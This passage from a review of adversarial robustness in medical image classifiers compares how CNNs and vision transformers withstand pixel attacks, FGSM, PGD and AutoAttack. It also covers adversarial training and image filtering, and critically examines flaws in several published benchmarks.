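The program compares each new candidate with an old one and keeps whichever lowers the network's confidence in the original label more. In a targeted attack, it keeps whichever raises confidence in the desired label more. Over up to 100 rounds, it may submit about 10,000 altered versions of a single image. Unlike the perturbation budget ε, the pixel limit lets a few pixels change by any amount while the rest stay the same.

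On COVID-19 X-rays, changing one pixel caused ResNet50 to classify 21% of normal images as diseased, compared with 18% for DenseNet121. With three pixels, the rates were 22% and 16%. Changing three pixels also caused ResNet50 to classify 4% of pneumonia images as normal, compared with 7% for DenseNet121. The test set had only 100 normal and 100 pneumonia images, so neither network was clearly more robust.

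The image's class mattered much more. In a separate pneumonia dataset, changing one pixel flipped ResNet50's label to "pneumonia" for 64% of normal X-rays, but never flipped a pneumonia X-ray to "normal". Without any attack, ResNet50 labelled 35% of normal X-rays "pneumonia". On skin lesions, the attack succeeded on 80% of dermatofibromas, the rarest class in the dataset, and on 4% of ordinary moles, the most common. Networks may be easier to fool on classes they rarely saw in training, although the classes also differ in appearance.

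### Different rankings under damage and under attack

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) compared how image damage and gradient attacks affect four small networks. One was ZACH-ViT, a vision transformer that ignores where each patch of the image came from. They trained each network from random weights on seven medical datasets, with only 50 images per class. The damage consisted of noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and missing patches, each at three levels.

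The table gives each network's average place among the four, so 1 would mean first on every dataset.

| Network | Clean | Damaged | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

ABMIL, which combines information from separate patches by weighting each one, ranked third on damaged images but first under PGD. Its first place has little practical value because the scores were so low. On retinal scans under PGD, ABMIL scored 0.040 and ZACH-ViT 0.011, where 1 is perfect.

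ABMIL also kept 96% of its clean performance on damaged images, against 92% for ZACH-ViT. As with AlexNet, this partly reflects a low starting point. On colon tissue, ABMIL's score fell from 0.257 to 0.253 and ZACH-ViT's from 0.461 to 0.443, so ZACH-ViT lost more but still scored far higher. The experiment shows that the two kinds of robustness can diverge, but not how they diverge in ResNet, Inception, Xception or MobileNet, because it included none of them.

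### Training data and augmentation

How a network is trained seems to explain at least as much of the variation as its architecture. The clearest example is MobileNetV2 on the breast cancer images. When Maliamanis and colleagues added images with missing detail to its training set, its accuracy at order 100 rose from 56.67% to 86.67%, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 85.00% to 88.33%. The best of the other four networks, without that training, had 71.67% at order 100. The other networks might have improved as much with the same training, and the test had only 60 images.

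Augmentation means adding altered copies of images to the training set. Di Salvo and colleagues tested it with ResNet18 on all 12 datasets. Without augmentation, the model's average area under the ROC curve on damaged images was 84.1%. RandAugment, a generic method that changes properties such as colour and sharpness, raised this by 3.9 points. Training on the benchmark's own types of damage raised it by 9.2 points, but the gain was only 4.0 points, about the same as RandAugment's, when the test used a category of damage absent from training.

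Training on simulated image faults can still help with images from other hospitals. Huang and colleagues report that training on their simulated slide faults beat AugMix, a generic method, by 8.3% and 15.3% on images from two different centres. Training data can also create a weakness. Katsch and colleagues found that performance fell when rulers and ink marks appeared selectively on one class during training, presumably because the network learned to treat them as signs of that diagnosis.

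Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that training for too long raised the error on damaged images by one or two points, while the error on clean images stayed level. By comparison, the range from VGG16 to ResNet50 on lymph node tissue was 5.7 points.

*MoPET* (2026) varied both the starting network and the fine-tuning method, then tested on MedMNIST-C. Image damage lowered median accuracy by about 8 points across the starting networks, and no two of them differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The fine-tuning method had a larger effect, and the least robust method, AdaptFormer, lost a median of 19.3 points. However, the three starting networks, CLIP, DINO and DINOv3, are named for their pretraining methods rather than their architectures. Comparing ResNet, Inception, Xception and MobileNet directly would require training all four with and without the same augmentation,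 which none of these studies did.

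## Adversarial training and image filtering on different architectures

Adversarial training augments the training set with copies of its images altered to fool the network being trained. In medical experiments it has often raised robust accuracy from almost zero to between 20% and 75%. It is less clear whether some architectures benefit more than others. Neethunath's group reports very large differences in its skin-lesion benchmark, but several of the figures suggest that something went wrong in the training or testing.

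### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker's inner problem is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low across the training images.

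No one can solve either problem exactly for a real network, so the training program alternates between them. It takes a batch of images, runs several steps of PGD on each against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked copies. It then computes new attacks for the next batch, because the weights have changed. Hirano's group, by contrast, retrained Inception v3 on small sets of fixed patterns.

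Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 90% on a clean X-ray, for a loss of 0.11, and 40% on the attacked copy, for a loss of 0.92. Ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this image, but adversarial training would adjust them a lot.

A common variant called TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty if the attack changes the network's output:

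loss = L(θ, x, y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f gives the class probabilities, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The inner problem adds a lot of computation, since each PGD step takes about as much as an ordinary weight update. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of pretrained networks, estimates that training with ten-step attacks takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Dong and colleagues measured a smaller increase, from 16.2 to 53.5 seconds per pass through 960 retinal photographs.

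Replacing PGD with FGSM saves time, but the network can overfit to the FGSM images, as Mądry's did. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes a related problem called label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM images becomes more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, and the network can learn to recognise the label from that change. The paper therefore advises against testing with the true-label version of FGSM.

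### The cost in clean accuracy

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with TRADES on five medical datasets. They used a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) and images of 32 × 32 pixels. AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced accuracy to almost zero after ordinary training, but accuracy stayed between 57% and 74% after TRADES. However, TRADES lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue images.

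The group also investigated why this happens. They used an attack to alter each training image until the network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. A doctor would have seen these images as mislabelled, but the new network still correctly labelled 59.2% of unaltered tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing. The faint patterns that attacks exploit therefore carry information about the diagnosis, so a network that learns to ignore them loses some accuracy.

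Those patterns are less reliable when images are damaged. On damaged retinal scans, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9%. Training on simulated damage might have achieved some of that gain with less computation, but Mouton's group did not try it.

Adversarial training can also improve performance on clean images. When Dong's group trained a ResNet-18 on ChestX-ray14 against attacks of 4/255, its area under the ROC curve rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on clean X-rays and from 14.0% to 51.7% under PGD at the same budget. The group suggested that small attacks work as useful augmentation because X-rays have such similar backgrounds and anatomy.

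### The skin-lesion benchmark after adversarial training

Neethunath and colleagues adversarially trained their five networks with ten steps of PGD at 2/255, then tested them at 4/255. The last column gives accuracy under their strongest test, the reduced AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean area under ROC curve | FGSM | PGD | Reduced AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.27% | 92.0% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |
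| DenseNet121 | 70.15% | 67.3% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| ResNet50 | 60.15% | 45.2% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.52% | 39.3% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.15% | 88.9% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |

The group concluded that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend and that architectures built for efficiency, such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, are exceptionally hard to defend. The last column seems to support this, but the other columns make most of the ranking doubtful.

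ResNet50 labelled 397 of the 660 clean images correctly, compared with 546 after FGSM and 437 even after PGD. FGSM is meant to cause errors, but it must have corrected the network's labels for at least 149 images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. If images had counted only when the network labelled them correctly both before and after the attack, ResNet50's FGSM score could not have exceeded its clean accuracy of 60.15%.

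ResNet50 was also a poor classifier of clean images. About 55% of the images are benign, so labelling every image benign would have been only five percentage points less accurate. Its area under the ROC curve, 45.2%, is worse than guessing. The reported accuracy and F1 score (which combines missed cancers and false alarms) imply that ResNet50 detected 74 of about 300 malignant lesions, compared with 269 after ordinary training. EfficientNet-B2 detected 250 malignant lesions but also labelled about 300 of the 360 benign ones malignant.

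### Possible causes of the odd results

Accuracy rose under FGSM, which label leaking would explain. But according to the paper, the networks trained on ten-step PGD attacks, and *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) associates label leaking with training on one-step attacks.

Batch normalisation is a more likely cause. It rescales each feature map using the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and stored averages afterwards. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that clean and attacked images produce significantly different averages, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same in a 26-layer ResNet. If Neethunath's networks trained only on attacked images, their stored averages would suit those images and distort clean ones. ConvNeXt normalises each image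 separately, but the other four networks use batch normalisation, and three of them were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images.

The testing could also be at fault. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that accuracy on attacked handwritten digits rose from 7% to 69% when the network used averages from the attacked test batch instead of its stored averages. If the test program did this during FGSM and PGD but not during the other tests, the networks would look too robust under those two attacks. That could explain why ResNet50 scored 66.21% under PGD but only 27.88% under the reduced AutoAttack, which has the same budget and relies partly on the same loss. ConvNeXt's scores on those two tests were only five points apart.

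The published figures cannot confirm either explanation. Recomputing the stored averages on clean images and then running every test with the same settings would help distinguish between them.

### Which part of the ranking survives

ConvNeXt's first place is credible because its accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger, and its 73.79% is well above the 55% that always answering "benign" would score. The other four networks all scored below that 55% baseline under the reduced AutoAttack. The ranking of DenseNet121, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 means little if faulty normalisation affected each of them differently.

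MobileNetV2's failure may be real. Its accuracy also falls steadily from test to test, and its area under the ROC curve on clean images is 88.9%, so it had learned to tell the lesions apart. Under the reduced AutoAttack, it labelled only one image correctly. But the group trained it only once, at half the test budget, and did not adjust the learning rate for each network, so the result does not establish that MobileNetV2 is hard to defend in general.

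Experiments on other images also favour ConvNeXt. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on five sets of photographs and one of satellite images, tuning the training settings for each network. A ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million weights ranked first overall. Among networks with 25 to 30 million weights, including ResNet50, versions of a smaller ConvNeXt took the top three places. The ranking combines accuracy on clean, damaged and attacked images, so it does not measure robust accuracy alone.

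In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a large ConvNeXt kept 60.1% accuracy on ImageNet under the more damaging of two attacks at 4/255, while ResNet-101 kept 42.2%. However, the ConvNeXt had more than four times as many weights and was trained longer and with stronger augmentation.

Changing the architecture usually brings smaller gains than the 27-point lead ConvNeXt had over DenseNet121 on skin lesions. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that its redesigned ResNets beat earlier robust designs by 1.5 and 2.3 points under AutoAttack. In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), an automated search found a network with 4.4 million weights that scored 48.1% under attack, while ResNet-50 scored 45.4%. Part of ConvNeXt's lead on skin lesions may therefore come from faults in the other networks.

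### MobileNetV2 in other experiments

Dong and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and a large Wide ResNet on retinal photographs with four grades of disease and skin photographs with three classes. The table shows accuracy under the full AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit in the skin-lesion benchmark. MART and HAT are two more variants of adversarial training.

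| Training method | Retina: ResNet-18 | Retina: MobileNetV2 | Retina: Wide ResNet | Skin: ResNet-18 | Skin: MobileNetV2 | Skin: Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard (PGD) | 28.3% | 24.2% | 41.5% | 20.9% | 23.2% | 31.8% |
| TRADES | 12.5% | 25.0% | 42.8% | 12.7% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| MART | 36.7% | 26.8% | 40.3% | 14.0% | 25.3% | 33.8% |
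| HAT | 1.7% | 27.5% | 43.9% | 12.5% | 27.3% | 34.7% |

MobileNetV2 can become more robust. It kept between 23% and 28% accuracy here, compared with 0.15% in Neethunath's test at half the attack budget. On skin photographs, it beat ResNet-18, a network about three times its size, with each of the four kinds of adversarial training.

Dong's group concluded that robustness depends strongly on a network's capacity, because the Wide ResNet did much better than MobileNetV2 under attack. But the Wide ResNet was also the better classifier on clean images. With standard adversarial training, it led by 11.8 points on clean skin photographs and by only 8.6 points on attacked ones. On retinal photographs, its lead was larger under attack, at 17.3 points compared with 13.0 on clean images.

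The ResNet-18 figures are harder to interpret. On retinal photographs they range from 1.7% to 36.7% depending on the training method, while the other two networks' figures vary by less than four points. The group may have used different settings for ResNet-18, and the retinal test set has only 240 images.

Results on photographs also show no consistent weakness in MobileNetV2. In *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020), MobileNetV2 kept 53.9% accuracy on house numbers under the most damaging of four attacks, compared with 48.8% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found MobileNetV2 slightly ahead of a small ResNet under PGD (44.4% against 43.1%) but well behind under the Carlini-Wagner attack (30.2% against 39.8%).

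### One-step training and distillation on small images

Yenumala and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, on medical images enlarged from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained against attacks of about 0.3/255 and tested against attacks as strong as 1.3/255. The table gives accuracy before and after adversarial training.

| Images | Network | Clean: before → after | FGSM: before → after |
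|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | DenseNet121 | 84.0% → 78.9% | 38.5% → 59.0% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 78.9% → 71.8% | 44.9% → 74.4% |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet121 | 88.6% → 86.9% | 54.0% → 64.1% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 84.3% → 77.1% | 50.6% → 62.0% |
| | ResNet50 | 86.7% → 84.9% | 70.8% → 74.8% |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet121 | 72.8% → 72.9% | 51.1% → 63.4% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 68.1% → 65.5% | 58.0% → 66.3% |
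| | ResNet50 | 71.8% → 71.0% | 57.1% → 67.8% |
| Retinal scans | DenseNet121 | 77.8% → 75.3% | 34.4% → 58.1% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 69.3% → 61.8% | 29.5% → 48.5% |

The group reported that MobileNetV2 improved most, especially on breast ultrasound and skin lesions. This is the opposite of Neethunath's finding, but the evidence is weak. About 73% of the breast images in the training set are normal or benign, and about 67% of the skin images show ordinary moles. MobileNetV2's scores under attack, 74.4% and 66.3%, are close to what it would get by always predicting the most common class. On breast images, it was also more accurate under attack than on clean images, which is typical of label leaking.

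The small images also make the test easier. Simon-Gabriel estimates that the summed input gradient is about seven times smaller at 32 × 32 pixels than at 224 × 224. The group did not adversarially train ResNet50 on the retinal scans because its hardware could not handle the computation.

Yenumala's group also tried knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". With DenseNet121 as the teacher, the student scored 78.7% on clean retinal scans and 77.1% under FGSM at 1.3/255. On skin lesions it scored 69.0% on clean images and 68.7% under FGSM, again close to the share of ordinary moles in the dataset.

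The retinal result looks excellent, but FGSM is a poor test of it because distillation can make a network overconfident, which can cause gradient masking. The experiment did not include PGD or AutoAttack, or a comparison with the same student trained without distillation. It also used only one teacher, so it cannot show whether some architectures benefit more than others.

### Filtering images before classification

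Filtering takes much less computation than adversarial training because it cleans each image before classification and leaves the network unchanged. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 with six filters, including blur, JPEG compression and a filter that reduces the number of brightness levels. They used 500 everyday photographs that all three networks classified correctly, and attacked them only with FGSM.

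At the smallest budget, the best filter for each network recovered the correct label for 52% of the images that had fooled ResNet50, 26% of those that had fooled MobileNetV2 and 0.6% of those that had fooled EfficientNetB0. The group concluded that filtering fails on networks with depthwise separable convolutions, and suggested that these convolutions produce attacks more closely aligned with the boundaries between classes.

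The EfficientNetB0 result probably has a simpler cause, a mismatch in pixel ranges. The paper measures image quality by signal-to-noise ratio, which should fall as the attack grows. For EfficientNetB0 it stayed at 4.56 decibels at every attack budget, equivalent to a typical pixel change of 59% of the full brightness range. Mukta's group attributed this to the network's internal scaling and left EfficientNetB0 out of the quality analysis. But the EfficientNetB0 implementation they used expects pixel values from 0 to 255, while they describe their images as running from −1 to 1. If the program clipped the attacked images to the narrower range, they would have turned almost black, and no filter could have restored them.

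ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 may also have faced unequal attacks. At the largest attack budget, the reported image quality implies a typical pixel change of about 25/255 for ResNet50 and 12/255 for MobileNetV2. At the smallest budget, image quality was the same for both, so unequal attacks do not explain the difference between 52% and 26%.

The transfer results are also suspicious. Attacks transferred between ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 succeeded in 100% of cases, in both directions and at every budget. At the smallest budget, white-box attacks succeeded in only 94.2% of cases on ResNet50 and 90.8% on MobileNetV2. Transferred attacks should normally succeed less often than white-box attacks, because the gradients of the two networks only partly agree. The two networks expect pixel values in different formats, so a program that passed images from one to the other without converting them could cause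 errors even without an attack. Sending unaltered photographs through the same steps would test this. Until that is done, the transfer results cannot support the group's claim that they rule out explanations based on gradients.

Mukta and colleagues also proposed detecting attacks by flagging any image for which filtering changes the network's output by more than a set amount. But they argue that filtering changes EfficientNetB0's output a lot for clean images and very little for attacked ones. If so, the detector would mostly flag clean images.

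Even with these problems fixed, the experiment would provide little evidence about protection from a determined attacker, because the attacker in it does not know about the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it when computing the attack. Filtering also carries a particular risk in medicine. Dong's group points out that signs of disease often occupy only a few pixels, which a filter may remove along with the attack.

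## Vision transformers compared with ResNet and other CNNs

A 2022 study of cancer slides recommended vision transformers as a way to resist attacks without the extra work of adversarial training. Its transformer withstood attacks that sharply reduced a ResNet's accuracy, but most of those attacks changed each pixel by less than half a brightness step. Under attacks that make larger changes, ordinarily trained transformers and CNNs have both failed.

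### Patches and attention

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Attention layers then combine information from all the patches. For every patch, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V:

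attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between one patch's query and every key into weights that sum to one. The patch's new vector is the average of all the values, using those weights. If a patch's query matches three keys equally well and the rest hardly at all, those three values get a weight of about a third each. One attention layer can therefore link opposite corners of an image, whereas a 3 × 3 filter combines only neighbouring positions.

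Gradient attacks usually add fine, rapidly varying patterns, and some researchers expected transformers to ignore more of this detail than CNNs do. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* cites a 2021 comparison in which a small ViT was up to 46% more robust to PGD than several CNNs, apparently because it learned higher-level features. But attention links every patch to every other, so changing a few patches can affect the representation of the whole image. *AMGAA*, a paper on attacking transformers, describes an earlier attack that exploits this by altering selected patches, and notes that transformers may be more vulnerable to it than CNNs.

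### Cancer slides and very small budgets

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained a ResNet50 and a ViT to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer and two of stomach cancer. The training slides came from 897 kidney patients and 191 stomach patients, and the test slides from 249 patients per task at other hospitals. The group averaged each network's predictions over 100 random tiles per slide.

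The table shows the area under the ROC curve before and after a PGD attack. The attack budgets are in units of 1/255, assuming that pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Cancer | Network | Training | Clean | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | ResNet50 | Ordinary | 96.0% | 91.9% | 74.9% | 42.9% |
| Kidney | ViT | Ordinary | 95.8% | 94.4% | 90.8% | 82.7% |
| Kidney | ResNet50 | Adversarial | 95.4% | 95.1% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
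| Kidney | ViT | Adversarial | 93.8% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 90.6% |
| Stomach | ResNet50 | Ordinary | 78.2% | 38.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Stomach | ResNet50 | Adversarial | 75.4% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
| Stomach | ViT | Adversarial | 73.7% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 65.7% |

With ordinary training, the ViT was far more robust than ResNet50 on kidney cancer, and the group reports a significant advantage on stomach cancer too. But adversarial training helped ResNet50 more than switching to a ViT. At the largest attack budget in the table, the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 93.2% on kidney cancer, compared with 82.7% for the ordinarily trained ViT. When both networks were adversarially trained, ResNet50 was ahead on kidney cancer and the ViT was ahead on stomach cancer at the two larger budgets.

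The group also attacked 450 individual kidney tiles. At 0.38/255, AutoAttack succeeded against ResNet50 on 48.7% of tiles and against the ViT on 13.3%. It succeeded on 56.9% against BiT, a ResNet with more weights and pretraining data than ResNet50, so size and pretraining data alone do not seem to explain the ViT's lower rate.

At a budget of 25.5/255, the ViT's lead disappeared. AutoAttack and Square Attack both had success rates of 54.9% for ResNet50, 58.0% for BiT and 55.8% for the ViT. These rates are probably the highest possible, because both attacks may have skipped the tiles that a network had already mislabelled and succeeded on all the others. If so, AutoAttack at 0.38/255 flipped 219 of the 247 tiles that ResNet50 had labelled correctly, but only 60 of the ViT's 251.

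The ViT's advantage at 0.38/255 is large but of limited practical use, because saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase all three of the smaller attacks. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested no attacks between 0.38/255 and 25.5/255, a range that includes the budgets of 1/255 to 8/255 common in other studies.

One suggested explanation for the ViT's resistance is that its input gradients were smaller, but this may only mean that an attack needs a larger budget. Another is that its deep layers grouped images of the same cancer subtype more tightly and separated the groups more widely. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) provides a counterexample to the second explanation. It used a gradient-based search to make unnoticeable changes to medical images, and a vision transformer's representation of one image came to match that of another.

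### Larger budgets in medical tests

Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, compared a CNN, MobileNetV3, with two transformers, a small ViT and Swin-Tiny, on 27,558 images of blood cells, half of them infected with malaria. Swin-Tiny computes attention within small windows of the image. They also compressed the networks for use on cheap devices by storing the weights as 8-bit integers.

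Under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03 (7.7/255 if pixels ranged from 0 to 1), the accuracy of MobileNetV3, the ViT and the compressed Swin-Tiny fell to 0%. Compression had appeared to protect Swin-Tiny against FGSM, under which the compressed version kept 68.0% accuracy and the uncompressed version 15.0%. The group attributed this apparent protection to gradient masking. A smaller PGD budget might have shown differences between the three networks.

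The study of ZACH-ViT by Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also found severe losses. Three of the four networks it tested, ZACH-ViT, Minimal-ViT and TransMIL, are transformers, and all four have fewer than a million weights. The scores below are averages over ten-step PGD attacks with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The score is the area under the ROC curve for breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, and for the rest it is the F1 score averaged over the classes.

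| Images | ABMIL: clean → PGD | Minimal-ViT: clean → PGD | TransMIL: clean → PGD | ZACH-ViT: clean → PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.232 → 0.102 | 0.502 → 0.150 | 0.634 → 0.108 | 0.597 → 0.125 |
| Colon tissue | 0.257 → 0.079 | 0.432 → 0.139 | 0.523 → 0.111 | 0.461 → 0.127 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.706 → 0.082 | 0.611 → 0.071 | 0.633 → 0.079 | 0.642 → 0.071 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.804 → 0.309 | 0.681 → 0.141 | 0.808 → 0.242 | 0.813 → 0.231 |
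| Skin lesions | 0.202 → 0.073 | 0.211 → 0.043 | 0.298 → 0.070 | 0.301 → 0.074 |
| Retinal scans | 0.219 → 0.040 | 0.213 → 0.008 | 0.258 → 0.008 | 0.304 → 0.011 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.224 → 0.065 | 0.384 → 0.060 | 0.394 → 0.049 | 0.388 → 0.051 |

No transformer scored above 0.25 under PGD on any dataset. On average, ZACH-ViT kept 18% of its clean score and ABMIL kept 30%. None of the networks was a standard CNN, and all were small and not pretrained, so their results are a poor guide to how a large pretrained ViT would perform.

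### The tuberculosis study

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification*, the 2026 preprint on tuberculosis screening, compares vision transformers directly with CNNs. Its transformers were ViT Base; DeiT, a ViT with a training recipe that needs less data; and DISTL, which also learns from unlabelled X-rays. The table shows accuracy in the white-box tests on the preprint's two datasets, one with very uneven classes and one with more even ones.

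| Network | Very uneven: clean | FGSM | PGD | More even: clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 96.7% | 53.9% | 47.2% | 94.9% | 0.5% | 21.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 97.6% | 49.7% | 41.3% | 93.8% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| MobileNet v3 | 98.5% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 94.3% | 46.6% | 45.4% |
| ViT Base | 96.2% | 3.7% | 12.4% | 94.2% | 34.5% | 29.9% |
| DeiT | 98.2% | 21.0% | 19.1% | 95.2% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
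| DISTL | 98.8% | 35.9% | 29.8% | 93.6% | 5.1% | 21.7% |

Under PGD, every network lost more than half its accuracy on both datasets. On the very uneven dataset, all three CNNs did better than all three transformers under both attacks. On the other dataset, DeiT came first, while ResNet50 and DenseNet121 came last under PGD.

This reversal probably comes from a fault in the second test. F1 combines precision (the share of a class's predictions that are right) with recall (the share of its images that the network finds). In all 16 white-box results for ResNet50, DenseNet121, ViT Base and DISTL on the more even dataset, F1 and accuracy a fit the formula

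F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

to within rounding. This is what happens when every test image belongs to one class, because precision is then 100% and recall equals accuracy. If the attacked images did all come from one class, the accuracies mostly show how often each network happened to choose that class. That would help explain why ResNet50 scored 0.5% under FGSM, 21.0% under PGD and 53.5% under a third attack that is nearly identical to PGD.

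The results on the very uneven dataset also have a problem, because adversarial training with PGD lowered ResNet50's accuracy under PGD from 47.2% to 39.6%, whereas in most other studies it greatly improved accuracy. The preprint's large drops in accuracy agree with the malaria results, but we cannot tell from its figures which family is more robust.

### Attention blocks inside a CNN

An earlier approach kept the CNN and added attention to it. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* replaced the last layers of ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet-v2 with an attention block, which gives more weight to some parts of the image, then attacked the original and modified versions of each network with PGD.

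Adding attention made ResNet-50 more robust on two of three tasks. On skin lesions, it lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 88.0%, but at an attack budget of 0.01 the version with attention still beat random guessing, while the plain version scored 0%. Attention also helped on retinal photographs at larger budgets. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, the plain version was usually one or two points ahead. Attention gave Inception-ResNet-v2 almost no benefit on skin or retinal images and made it clearly less robust on X-rays.

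ResNet-50's improvement may have come from dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, rather than from attention. The new block added both, and the plain ResNet-50 had no dropout in its final layers. The plain Inception-ResNet-v2 already had dropout, and adding attention to it made little difference on the two tasks where ResNet-50 had improved.

The attack budgets are also doubtful, because both versions of ResNet-50 kept 80.5% accuracy on the X-rays at 0.32, which would be about 82/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a budget of 1/255 reduced a ResNet-50 to 0% accuracy on chest X-rays. The attack may have failed, or the pixels may have been on a wider scale.

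### Photographs with matched training

The main objection to early claims that transformers are more robust than CNNs is that the networks compared differed in size and training. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a ViT that has about 86 million. The two families had also differed in training data, length of training and augmentation. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) makes the same criticism.

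A comparison can also subject one model to a stronger attack than the other. Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, reported that PGD reduced a ViT's accuracy in classifying skin diseases from 94.4% to 27.6%, but ResNet-50's only from 94.2% to 70.0%. They appear to have computed the attacks on the ViT and then tested them on the CNNs, which would mean that the ViT faced a white-box attack and ResNet-50 an easier transfer attack.

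Bai's group compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, the two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%). Under AutoAttack with perturbations of about 0.26/255, DeiT-S was 22.1% accurate and ResNet-50 was 17.8% accurate, but both fell to 0% at 4/255.

The group then adversarially trained both networks. DeiT-S initially failed to learn because strong augmentation combined with attacks made the images too hard. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes solved this. The transformer then did better than a standard ResNet-50, but not better than one that also used GELU, the smooth activation function in DeiT-S. The table shows the results at 4/255.

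| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

This agrees with *RobArch*, where SiLU, another smooth activation function, brought one of the largest gains. The training differed between networks, since each kept the optimiser and augmentation that suited it. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed when it used the transformer's optimiser.

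In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, which are also similar in size. They improved the training in stages and tried replacing each network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a convolutional stem (a few small convolutions). The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255, and each column keeps the changes from the previous one.

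| Network | Basic training | Ordinary pretraining added | Heavy augmentation added | 300 passes instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

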